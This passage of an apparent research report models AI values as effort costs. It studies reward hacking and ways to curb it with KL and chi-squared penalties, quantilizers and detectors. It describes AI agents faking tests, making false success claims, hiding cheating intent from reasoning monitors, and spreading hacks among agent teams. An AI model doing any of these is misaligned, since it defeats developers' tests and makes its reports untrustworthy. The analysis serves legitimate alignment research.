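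The private game is harder to interpret. Of the 24 dictators, 13 planned to give something, and all 13 stayed. They may have enjoyed giving, or they may have felt that leaving would be just as bad as staying and giving nothing, in which case they had no reason to leave. To find out whether they were like Anna, the researchers would have had to charge them for the chance to give.

### Fundraisers at the door

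DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) ran this test at people's homes in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*. Their fundraisers approached 7,668 households near Chicago on behalf of a local children's hospital or a little-known charity from another state. Some households had no warning, while others found a flyer on the doorknob a day ahead giving the hour of the visit. Some of these flyers had a "do not disturb" box to check. People who were warned should try to be home for the visit if they enjoy giving, and out if they only dislike refusing.

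Without a flyer, 41 percent of households opened the door. The plain flyer lowered that share by 9 percent, and the flyer with the box lowered it by 23 percent. The plain flyer didn't reduce donations, perhaps because some people stayed home to give while others avoided the visit. The flyer with the box reduced the share of households that gave by 28 percent for the hospital and 40 percent for the other charity, and nearly all the lost donations were $10 or less. People who liked the cause but not the visit could have donated by mail or online, but only one household did.

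DellaVigna and colleagues used these results and a separate experiment on how much people value their time to estimate both motives. In their model, giving nothing to the hospital's fundraiser feels like losing $3.75. The discomfort shrinks steadily as the gift grows, disappears at $10, and doesn't affect anyone who is out. For the other charity, refusing feels like losing $1.44. About three-quarters of households get no satisfaction from giving to either charity. The model fitted the data far worse when it left out the discomfort from refusing.

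By these estimates, each dollar given to the hospital relieves only about 38 cents' worth of discomfort, so pressure alone never produces a donation. The donor must also like the cause a little. Someone who values giving the first dollar at 85 cents would give nothing unprompted. The model predicts that this person would give about $3.80 to a fundraiser at the door and end up $3.37 worse off than if they had been out. The researchers estimate that about half of donors would rather have missed the visit. The average visit for the hospital left a household $1.10 worse off and raised 24 cents after expenses.

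How a fundraiser asks greatly affects both how many people avoid the request and how much they give. In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main entrances of a supermarket near Boston for four days before Christmas in 2009. The bell ringers either stayed silent or tried to make eye contact and said "please give today". Hardly anyone changed doors to avoid a silent bell ringer, but when the bell ringer spoke, nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used that door went another way. Speaking still raised the number of donors by 55 percent and the amount they gave by 69 percent.

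Some shoppers were more like Anna. Adding a second speaking bell ringer at the other door raised the number of donors by only 65 percent. The two doors were about equally busy, so some donors had probably gone out of their way to reach the bell ringer when there was only one.

The experiment had a serious flaw. The researchers didn't realize shoppers could also use a side door, so they had to infer how many did from the drop in traffic at the other two doors. They also had only 16 blocks of time to compare. When they later counted shoppers at the same hours without bell ringers, they found no similar gaps in traffic. A replication also found avoidance.

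Andreoni and colleagues think the people who avoided the bell ringer were avoiding a temptation to be generous, as a dieter avoids chocolate cake, and were not callous. In their account, a shopper may calmly decide in the parking lot how much to give this year, but a direct appeal then stirs up feelings that lead the shopper to give more than planned or to feel guilty for refusing.

### Choosing not to know

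People can also avoid an occasion to act well by not finding out that they are in one. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had dictators choose between options A and B. In each cell below, the first amount goes to the dictator and the second to the stranger.

| Option | If their interests conflict | If their interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 and $1 | $6 and $5 |
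| B | $5 and $5 | $5 and $1 |

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) summarizes the results. When dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, 74 percent chose B. Other dictators knew only that the two situations were equally likely, but could click a button to find out for free which one they were in. Of these, 44 percent didn't click, and 86 percent of those who didn't chose A. Among those who clicked and discovered a conflict, only 25 percent chose A.

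Reward terms and surcharges lead to opposite predictions about the button. Suppose two dictators would both choose B if they knew there was a conflict. The first counts each of the stranger's dollars as worth 50 cents. The second ignores the stranger's money but would feel two dollars worse after knowingly choosing A in a conflict. Looking raises the first dictator's average payoff from $7.50 to $8, because they can choose B when B is better, so they would pay up to 50 cents to look. It lowers the second dictator's average payoff from $6 to $5.50, because half the time they would have to give up a dollar, so they would pay up to 50 cents to avoid looking.

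The finding has held up well. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 published studies of this game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 people, or 45 percent, chose without looking, with the share ranging from 16 to 73 percent. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues) analyzed a broader set of related experiments, in which 40 percent of people avoided the information and altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points.

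Some of this ignorance may have nothing to do with guilt. People may not notice the button or may not think through what it would tell them. In one experiment that Grossman and Hua describe, ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose whether to look, and fell further when they would see the payoffs unless they declined. A default policy of not clicking would produce this pattern. But people easily overcome the same default when ignorance no longer excuses a selfish choice, which suggests that many of them use ignorance as an excuse. Spiekermann's kinder explanation is that some people believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help.

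An AI system could avoid information in a similar way. Suppose training has made it difficult for the coding agent to write "the bug is fixed" when the agent has evidence that it isn't. Skipping the last test would then make the sentence easier to write. A reward for accurate reports would instead give the agent a reason to run the test.

### What lying costs

Economists have measured the cost of lying more thoroughly than any other moral cost. Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, found that people lie mainly when they gain a lot or when the lie does little harm. A fixed cost of lying can't explain why the harm matters. If every lie felt like losing three dollars, people would tell any lie that earned them more than that, however much the victim lost. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in a paper also called *Deception*, argue that guilt can explain the pattern. Dana and colleagues adapted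 their formula for the dictator game from earlier work by two of these three economists.

In other experiments, lying harms no one except perhaps the experimenter. Participants roll a die in private, as in the memory-load experiments, and earn more for reporting higher numbers. A group that reports too many high numbers must include some liars. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the die paid one to six dollars, honest reports would average $3.50 and people who always claimed a six would average $6, so this result corresponds to an average of about $4.13.

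Raising the payments as much as 500-fold made little difference to how much people lied. Neither a reward term worth a few dollars nor a modest surcharge on lying could have offset such stakes. Differences between people might explain this result. *Incentives and cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017) distinguishes people who never lie, people who lie whenever it pays, and people with a limited cost of lying, who lie once the incentive is large enough. If nearly everyone belonged to the first two groups, higher pay would hardly change the number of lies. In this report's terms, the first group has a hard constraint and the second doesn't value honesty.

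Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments to compare explanations and concluded that people want both to be honest and to appear honest. Someone who rolls a six and reports it may look like a liar, so wanting to appear honest can discourage even true reports of high numbers. These experiments measure how strongly people resist lying, but because participants have to report something, they don't show whether people would rather avoid the opportunity to lie.

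### Paying for fewer options

In most models of choice, an extra option can't make anyone worse off, because they can ignore it. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, published in 2001, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modeled people for whom ignoring an option is costly. Each option has two numbers: u, for how good it would be if nothing else were available, and t, for how tempting it is. The value of a set of options, which economists call a menu, is:

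value of the menu = (highest u + t on the menu) − (highest t on the menu)

The person chooses the option with the highest u + t. The cost of self-control is the most tempting option's t minus the chosen option's t.

Suppose a car dealer can tell a customer the truth about an engine, with a u of 5 and a t of 0, or lie about it, with a u of 0 and a t of 3. If the truth is the only option, the menu is worth 5. If the dealer can also lie, he still tells the truth, but the menu is worth only 2, so he would give up as many as 3 points to remove the lie from the menu. If the lie's t were 6, the dealer would lie, the menu would be worth 0, and removing the lie would be worth 5 points.

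Making lying take extra effort doesn't have this effect, because an agent that tells the truth never has to make that effort. The requests for money leave Ben worse off whether he gives or refuses, but an opportunity to lie doesn't harm an honest person unless it is hard to resist.

The weak-willed agent from the end of the previous section finds it hard to resist lying. It had a reward term of three for honesty, but its default log-odds of being honest were minus three. With one point at stake and a price of effort of one, a free choice is worth 1.3 points to it. If honesty were the only option, it would get three points without any effort, so it would give up as many as 1.7 points to lose the ability to lie. The agent with an honest habit would give up nothing. An experiment could use this difference to separate people who are honest by will from those who are honest by grace, for example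 by charging volunteers a small fee to have the computer record their die rolls. Some volunteers might pay only to appear honest, so the researchers would have to keep the choice private.

In Andreoni's supermarket, by contrast, the temptation was to give. Grossman and Hua mention a few people who commit themselves to generosity by refusing to find out how much it will cost them, but describe this as rare and easily disrupted by small changes to the experiment.

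### Penalties that end a task and bonuses that prolong it

Programmers who train artificial agents have long dealt with agents that seek out rewards and avoid penalties in unwanted ways. In Jensen's grid, each step short of the goal costs one point. An agent standing next to the cliff, 20 steps from the goal, would earn 31 points by walking to the goal and lose 100 by stepping off the cliff. If each step cost eight points instead, walking to the goal would lose 102 points, so the agent would do better to step off the cliff.

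Bonuses can have the opposite problem. In one early project, programmers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving toward its destination and didn't penalize it for moving away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on each lap.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell discussed the cyclist in a 1999 paper on reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to help an agent learn. They proved which additions are safe. The programmer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new situation s′, it receives an extra reward of:

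γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The extra rewards don't change the best policy, whatever potentials the programmer chooses.

The reason is easiest to see when γ is one. Suppose the potential is the number of tests that a program passes. The coding agent gains a point when a test starts passing and loses a point when one stops passing, so it gains nothing by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same test. If the potential drops to zero when the task ends, the extra rewards add up to the negative of the starting potential whatever the agent does, so they can't make one course of action better than another.

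Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any other kind of addition to the reward that depends only on the agent's situation, its action and what follows will change the best policy in some environment. A reward term for honesty has to change the best policy wherever lying would otherwise bring more reward. It therefore can't take the safe form, so its designer has to check what else it encourages. For example, an agent that gets a bonus each time it admits a mistake might make more mistakes.

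The formula for requests suggests a partial remedy. If an honest act costs the agent five points, the designer could reward honesty with five points and penalize dishonesty with one. The agent would then prefer honesty by one point and have no reason to seek or avoid occasions for it. But this works only when honesty costs exactly five points. If it costs four, the agent gains a point from each occasion and has a reason to create more. If it costs five and a half, the agent is still honest but loses half a point each time, so it has a reason to avoid these occasions.

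### How much an agent will pay to help

A related test measures how much effort an agent will make to act well once the occasion has arisen. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) introduces it with a charity volunteer who may be there only to impress a date. One could check by sending the date elsewhere, or by making the shifts longer, which someone with a moral motive should be more willing to put up with. Researchers used the same method on the rat with the lever.

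Mao and colleagues set two conditions for saying that one agent acts more morally than another. Rising costs must deter the first agent less than the other from morally relevant acts, but must still deter it from morally neutral ones. The second condition is needed because some people and machines persist in everything they do, however high the costs.

The researchers tested the method on small agents in a simulated orchard. A tall agent could pick and eat any fruit. Its short partner could digest only yellow fruit, couldn't reach the trees, and succeeded in picking fruit from shrubs only 30 percent of the time. The tall agent could help by picking yellow fruit and dropping it for the partner. To make helping harder, the researchers put a strip of desert between the yellow fruit and the red, so the tall agent had to spend time crossing an area with no food. They trained the agents with deserts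 up to 15 squares wide and tested them with deserts up to 20.

The tall agent's value was a penalty for getting ahead of its partner, equal at each moment to a fraction of the gap between their recent rewards. The researchers trained three tall agents, with fractions of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As the desert widened, the 0.75 agent consistently helped more than the 0.5 agent, and the 0.25 agent stopped helping.

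This would satisfy the first condition. The researchers didn't test the second and drew no conclusion about the agents' morality. They thought that if they had removed the partner, the agents probably wouldn't have noticed and would have kept behaving the same way.

The log-odds model shows why the second condition matters. At a price of effort of one, raising the stakes from one point to four cut the honesty of the agent with the honest default from 88 to 27 percent. At a price of five, its honesty would fall only from 94 to 90 percent. The agent's value is the same in both cases, and a high price of effort would make it equally resistant to changing any neutral habit. Comparing moral with neutral behavior would reveal that this resistance isn't specific to honesty. But the comparison wouldn't distinguish a reward term for honesty from an unusually strong habit of honesty, because the habit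 might not extend to other behavior.

Persistence also says little about whether an agent welcomes the chance to help. Suppose the tall agent would earn ten points on its own account and its partner two, and that helping would change these to eight and six. After the penalty for the gap, the tall agent's totals are:

| Fraction of the gap lost | Without helping | With helping | Loss compared with having no partner |
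|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 7.5 | 2 |

The first two agents help and the third doesn't, roughly as in the experiment. But the agent with the strongest motive to help also has the most to gain from getting rid of its partner. It is an extreme version of Ben, and a developer who measured only how much it helped might mistake it for Anna.

*Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, an experiment registered in 2026, adapts the human game from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* for language models. The AI systems divide money while the other party's payoff is hidden, and they can choose to reveal it before they decide. Some receive prompts that frame the decision in a particular way, and others receive no extra prompt. Human participants separately judge how acceptable the decisions are.

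If people avoid looking mainly to protect their self-image, a system without one should have less reason to avoid it. But a language model learns from human writing and might imitate human excuses. It might also reveal every hidden payoff out of a general habit of gathering information. Experimenters could control for this habit, as Mao's second condition suggests, by hiding some payoffs that affect nobody else and checking whether the model looks just as often. Deducting a few points for looking in some trials, and for not looking in others, would then help show whether the model's concern for the other party works more like Anna's or Ben's.

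## Reward hacking

Modeling an AI's values as effort costs might make reward hacking less likely, because the values would add no new reward for the agent to exploit. An agent rewarded for honesty can get the reward with anything that passes for honesty, and it always gains from getting more. If lying has an effort cost instead, an agent that never lies already avoids all of that cost, so it has nothing to gain by seeming more honest than it is.

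### What a cost leaves to counterfeit

Suppose some check examines the coding agent's edits for honesty, and the agent finds a disguise that gets a fake past the check without using more tokens. The agent could also write an honest-sounding report that nobody needs, which takes 10,000 tokens and does nothing for the task. With the numbers from the first example, the net points are:

| | Honest repair | Plain fake | Disguised fake | Unneeded report |
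|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward term | 11 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| Surcharge | 6 | 4 | 9 | −1 |

The disguise is worth five points to both agents, and both score higher with a disguised fake than with an honest repair. The agent with the surcharge gets no points for looking honest, but the disguise lets it keep all ten points for passing the test.

The check might be a separate program or the agent's own judgment. If it is the agent's own judgment, the disguise has to fool the agent itself. That may be harder, but the experiments on avoiding moral information show that people can fool themselves.

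Penalties for cheating have led AI systems to hide it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes earlier work in which a monitor read models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. When researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained models kept cheating but stopped stating their intent in their reasoning.

The argument holds in the last column of the table, where the agent with the reward term gains four points from each unneeded report. It therefore has a reason to keep writing them, like the simulated cyclist that rode in circles. The agent with the surcharge has no such reason. A surcharge thus removes the incentive to perform unneeded honest acts, but the agent still has an incentive to disguise dishonest ones.

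### Rewards with a ceiling

A designer can get the same advantage by capping a reward. If the agent can earn five points for honesty only once per task, extra reports earn nothing. The advantage comes from limiting the total, and a cost is one way to do that.

Developers could also take advantage of an upper limit on something an AI already wants. Suppose an AI mainly cares about its score on each task, which runs from zero to one. Developers could promise it 0.9 for every task on which they don't catch it cheating or undermining them, and another 0.1 for success. If the AI can't do a task honestly, it gets 0.9 for failing honestly and 1 for cheating undetected, so cheating raises its expected score only if the chance of getting caught is below 10 percent. Without the promise, an honest failure earns nothing, so cheating is worthwhile if there is any chance of getting away with it.

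This plan has two obvious weaknesses. An AI that is sure of a score of 0.9 may not try very hard for the rest. And if it also wants something more dangerous, such as power, that desire could drive its behavior once its desire for a high score is satisfied.

The plan also requires a limit on how much the AI wants. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and values each one equally. If a rebellion had a one percent chance of yielding a trillion paperclips, developers would have to offer the AI the equivalent of ten billion to keep it loyal. Similarly, a large enough expected gain would outweigh any finite effort cost on rebelling.

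Capping a reward can also distort the task. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of an agent that trades stocks. Much of its profit or loss may come from a few extreme days, but an agent with a capped reward has no incentive to consider how extreme they are.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Most hacks target the task reward, and a cost on dishonesty leaves that reward in place. Language-model training combines a cost with a reward at large scale, using a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. Engineers use this penalty partly to prevent reward hacking.

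Imagine a model that starts out solving a hard programming problem once in 1,000 attempts and hacking the test equally often. Either way it passes and earns one point. The earlier formula for the best policy then gives:

| Weight on the penalty (λ) | Correct solution | Hack | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 11% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 49% | 2% |

A heavy penalty prevents learning as much as it prevents hacking. Correct solutions and hacks start out equally common and earn the same reward, so they stay equally common at every penalty weight. If the starting model had solved the problem 100 times as often as it hacked the test, the best policy would keep that ratio. The penalty therefore preserves the starting model's tendency to work honestly, as long as honest work can earn the reward. If it can't, training makes only hacks more common.

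Experiments show a similar trade-off. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without any such penalty hacked its coding tests 49.8 percent of the time under the instructions used in training. Increasing the usual KL penalty reduced hacking, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points of its level before training. The paper's own method, which uses a KL penalty differently, reduced hacking while keeping the accuracy gains, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

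*Right in the Right Way* (2026) also found that a stronger penalty kept a model closer to human behavior but limited how much reward it gained. The paper's alternative was to train a second network to tell the model's responses from human ones, and to reward the model both for passing the task and for passing as human. The resulting model hacked very little and was nearly as accurate as one trained on a perfect measure of success, even though a tenth of the human examples contained hacks. The paper suggests that once hacking became common, the second network learned to classify hacks as machine-written, which reduced their reward. This resembles an added effort cost that grows as the hack becomes more common.

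Real training may not preserve the starting ratio of correct solutions to hacks, because it makes many small updates, and an update that makes one response more likely also affects others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what happens when a verifier, such as a set of tests, accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. It identifies two ways hacks can become a larger share of the accepted responses. First, training reinforces responses partly according to how often they already succeed, so common hacks get more reinforcement. Second, the features that distinguish correct responses from rejected ones may be even stronger in hacks, so learning from correct responses can also make hacks more likely.

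Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record alone can't guarantee a solution. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of response, A and B. The record is the same whether A is correct and B is the hack, or the other way around. Any rule that makes B rarer without making A rarer would do harm if B were the correct response. This applies to the KL penalty, because it depends only on the model and the verifier's verdicts. It limits how far the model moves but not in which direction.

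The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every case. A penalty can still help if engineers have another reason to think their starting model seldom hacks. A more direct remedy is to audit some of the accepted responses to find out which are correct. Moya and colleagues used such audits to correct the training of small simulated agents and a language model. Accepted errors fell and correct responses increased.

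Some developers now leave the KL penalty out, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

### Rare responses with enormous rewards

In the example above, passing a test was worth at most one point. Chatbots often learn instead from a reward model, a second network trained to predict how highly people would rate a response, and the size of its errors has no obvious upper limit.

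Suppose one response in a million gets a score of 10,000 because of such an error. A chatbot that learned to give this response once in every 1,000 replies would gain about ten points per reply on average. Its divergence from the starting model would be only 0.006, so almost any penalty on divergence would be too weak to stop it. If the error added five points instead of 10,000, the same change would gain only 0.005 points per reply.

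Kwa and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They treat the measured reward as the true quality of a response plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that larger errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, the model can always switch to a larger error and exploit it slightly less often. Some policies can then earn arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the starting model, while their responses are no better than that model's. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, relaxing the penalty on divergence improves the responses without limit.

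The researchers then checked two publicly available reward models. The scores mostly followed a rough bell curve, which is light-tailed. The researchers also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. The best ones were so improbable that using one once every hundred replies would have produced a divergence of about 13, for a gain of less than 0.03 points.

The worst case therefore seems unlikely for reward models like these, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. But errors are probably related to quality. In earlier experiments, training harder against a reward model eventually made responses worse, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this was because the responses with the largest errors also tended to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason chatbot training works. Enormous scores also can't fully explain why coding models hack,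 because a pass-or-fail test can't give them.

### Small departures that add up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that the usual penalty measures the wrong kind of distance. One of their examples is a simulated system that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its designers want healthy patients, but the measured reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. A system trained on this reward can give slightly less insulin than usual each time. A penalty on unusual doses then stays small, but the patients' blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

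Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often two policies reach each combination of situation and action. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence (χ²). This averages the ratio of new to old probabilities, rather than the logarithm of that ratio, and subtracts one. If a policy goes from using a hack in one attempt in 1,000 to using it in every attempt, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence is 999.

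They proved a guarantee for this measure. Let r be the correlation between the measured and the true reward under the starting policy. With both rewards in standard deviations:

true improvement ≥ (measured improvement − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

If r is 0.8, χ² is 4 and the measured reward improves by two standard deviations, the true reward must improve by at least one. If χ² is 16 instead, the true reward could fall by as much as half a standard deviation.

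The table shows the true reward in three of their five test environments, where higher is better. The first two columns are in thousands.

| | Insulin | Traffic control | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | 16.4 |
| Trained with no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | 9.2 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | 16.8 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | 16.9 |

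Either penalty prevented the collapse, but only the second improved diabetes treatment. These results use each penalty's best weight, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. Designers normally can't do that, though the chi-squared penalty also worked over a wider range of weights.

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, it makes no difference whether the penalty covers only actions or also situations. A coding agent takes many steps, so it is more like the insulin system.

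### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts with some default distribution of acts, which might be what a human would do. It ranks these acts by expected reward and picks at random from the top few percent. This limits how much more common any act can become than it was in the default distribution.

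If the model in the earlier example picked from its top one percent of responses, it would hack ten percent of the time, compared with 49 percent under the weakest KL penalty in the table, but it would also solve the problem only ten percent of the time. No response can become more than 100 times as likely as it was by default, so the average harm can't exceed 100 times the default average, whatever the harm is. Picking from the top ten percent lowers that limit to ten times.

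A comment on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, describes Taylor's proof that no other method earns more reward than a quantilizer for the same limit on expected harm. The proof applies when all the designer knows about the hidden harm is that the default policy causes a limited amount on average.

This only works if the default policy is good. *When to use quantilization* explicitly assumes that a teacher may forget to penalize some mistakes, but not the ones they often make themselves. Language models learn from human code, which contains plenty of shortcuts. If five percent of the default responses were high-scoring hacks, the top one percent could all be hacks.

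Repeated decisions are also a problem because if each of ten decisions can make an act ten times as likely, a particular sequence of ten acts can become ten billion times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by treating the unknown harm as a penalty in the reward, and shows how to calculate the resulting policy efficiently.

### Hacks usually take less effort

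An effort cost can also encourage hacking. A fake test takes 30,000 fewer tokens (3 units) than a repair, so a general cost per token favors the fake. If fakes carry an added cost of c units, the earlier formula gives the repair a lead of λ(c − 3) − d. When c is 2, the agent fakes the test at any λ, and raising λ widens the fake's lead. The added cost must exceed the 3 units of effort that the fake saves.

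*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference in effort to detect hacks. Its method, TRACE, cuts off the reasoning that a model writes before its answer at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and measures the reward at each point. The TRACE score is the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average reward. For example, with cuts after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the reasoning, a model that solves the problem honestly might get rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, for an average of 0.32. A model that has already found a leaked answer might get 0.8 and then 1 at every later point, for an average of 0.96. TRACE classifies a response as a hack if its score is higher than the model's average score before training.

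Wang and colleagues built loopholes into math and coding tasks. In some math problems, the correct answer was disguised as the problem's ID number. In others, the verifier accepted any negative number. With one coding loophole, any program containing "else" passed. To find out which responses depended on a leaked answer, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model still succeeded.

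TRACE was compared with a monitor, a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. Both were measured by F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that were right, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. In one comparison, TRACE came close to 1 on math, while the monitor leveled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

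The length of the reasoning and the divergence from the starting model changed in much the same way in models that hacked and models that didn't, so neither revealed the hacking. The hacking models often wrote a long, plausible solution to reach an answer they could have given at the start. A hack can therefore require much less effort than the model visibly puts into it. A per-token penalty would discourage the unnecessary reasoning without discouraging the hack.

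TRACE could also flag honest skill as cheating, because an agent that has practiced tracing bugs may know the answer early. This didn't happen in these experiments, where the scores of honestly trained models stayed flat. TRACE works by cutting reasoning short, so it can't measure a model that writes none, such as one small model that learned to exploit the "else" loophole without any written reasoning.

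In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) got better results than TRACE by looking at how the model's parameters would have to change to make a response more likely. They grouped responses with similar changes and inspected 16 examples from each group to decide which group was hacking. On code, this method scored about 0.8 and TRACE about 0.6. Early in training on math, before the hacking was obvious, TRACE reached 0.53 at most. Low effort is evidence of hacking, but not the most reliable evidence available.

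### Paying for claims

An agent can save even more effort by skipping the work and saying that it did it. In Su's model of personal assistants, the assistant chooses a hidden level of effort, then reports whether it succeeded, and receives a bonus if it reports success. If nobody checks, it always reports success. The bonus then no longer depends on the work, so the assistant has no reason to make an effort for it.

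A bonus for success can motivate effort if users verify the results, but weaker verification requires a larger bonus. Suppose high effort has a cost of two points to the assistant and raises its chance of success by 40 percentage points. If users verify every result, a bonus of five points is enough to make the effort worthwhile. The required bonus rises to ten points if verification is half as effective and to 50 if it is a tenth as effective, and without verification no bonus is large enough.

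Su also derives a limit on false reports. If three independent checks each catch half of them, only one false report in eight gets past all three. But more than one in eight of the reports that users believe may be false. Suppose the assistant succeeds at ten tasks out of 100 and claims success at all of them. About 11 of the 90 false claims get past the checks, along with the 10 true ones, so more than half of the claims that pass are false. The limit also requires the checks to be independent, but a trick that gets past one may well get past another.

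In Su's simulations, a system that combined checking with better allocation of resources cut the share of claimed successes that were false from 33 percent to 12 percent. Su programmed the simulated assistants to respond to incentives, so the result shows how the model behaves but doesn't predict how much a real AI would improve.

In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), training rewards a model for calling a program correct without proof, whether or not the program is correct. Such a reward can teach the model to bluff, but models that were better at producing proof bluffed less. Lowering the effort cost of honest work should help in cases like this, because honest work also earns a reward and becomes easier with skill.

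Su's assistant has no value that favors true reports. Adding an effort cost to false reports could give it one, but that cost would have to outweigh both the bonus and the effort saved by not doing the work.

### Renaming, splitting and delegating

Because the extra effort cost applies only to some acts, an agent can avoid it by changing what it does or how it describes the act. For example, the coding agent might describe a line that hard-codes the expected answer as "handling a special case". If the extra cost depends on recognizing the line as a fake, that description could remove it.

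An agent can reduce a KL penalty by splitting a dishonest act into small steps. Suppose it is dishonest half of the time by default. If it makes one decision certain to be dishonest, the divergence is 0.69. If it instead raises the chance of dishonesty from 50 to 60 percent in each of five separate decisions, the total divergence is only 0.10, although both changes add half a dishonest act on average. A fixed penalty for every lie would avoid this problem, but a fixed penalty for only serious lies would have a similar problem.

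An agent could also delegate the dishonest part of a task to another agent. MIRI's summary raises this problem for AI systems that aim only for a good enough result, because one easy way to get it is to build another system that maximizes. A quantilizer may avoid this if building such a system is very unusual under its default policy. But a coding agent that routinely hands out work to other agents delegates by default, so this protection may not apply to it.

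Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that hacking can spread between agents, and that systems that assigned tasks to different agents could come to favor the ones that hacked. Presumably this happens because hacks pass the tests, and it can happen without any agent deciding to delegate something dishonest. Hacks also survived when the system chose among several candidate solutions.

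A reward based on the result is harder to get around in these ways. If the agent loses five points whenever the bug is still there, it loses them no matter what it called the edit or who made it. But it is hard to check whether the bug is still there, and the hack exploited that same difficulty.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Vaid ran experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to test whether seeing one hack leads to others. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code for specific test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Seven percent of the agents who worked alone cheated. Other agents could read a record of their teammates' code. The results below come from several experiments with the same model.

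| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |

If agents copied a cheat only because they expected it to succeed, rejecting it should have brought cheating back to about four percent. It didn't, which suggests that seeing the cheat changed the agents' default policy. Their parameters stayed the same, so any new default must have come from the text they had just read.

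The label still mattered a lot. In log-odds, the difference between seeing only honest work and seeing an accepted cheat is about 6.4. Seeing a rejected cheat produces 2.5 of that difference, while seeing a cheat whose acceptance was reversed produces 3.9. In each case, the rest depends on the cheat still counting as accepted. These figures are rough because the experiments differed in other ways, but a changed default explains only part of the effect.

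In another experiment, agents cheated without having seen an example to imitate. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and no such statement. The single agents may have inferred from the statement that cheating would work, or they may have taken it as permission. In one open model, internal activity after seeing an accepted cheat was about halfway between its activity when working alone and when told explicitly that cheating was allowed.

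A rejected cheat might also spread because it shows agents how to cheat. In the terms used earlier, this would be a discount on cheating rather than a change in the default. Vaid found some support for this. Showing single agents an anonymous snippet of working cheat code raised the number that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60, and saying that the snippet came from a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. But the agents who cheated wrote their own code rather than pasting in the example.

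A rejection also may not lower an agent's expected reward very much, because the agents could run the visible tests themselves and see that a cheat passed. Agents cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail. When all six teammates had failed, 14 percent of agents cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. This fits a change in expected reward better than imitation, because there was no cheating to imitate.

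Any change in the agents' default behavior was fragile. Cheating seemed to carry over to a new task within one conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent of agents cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents who had seen an empty record both times. The rate was 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

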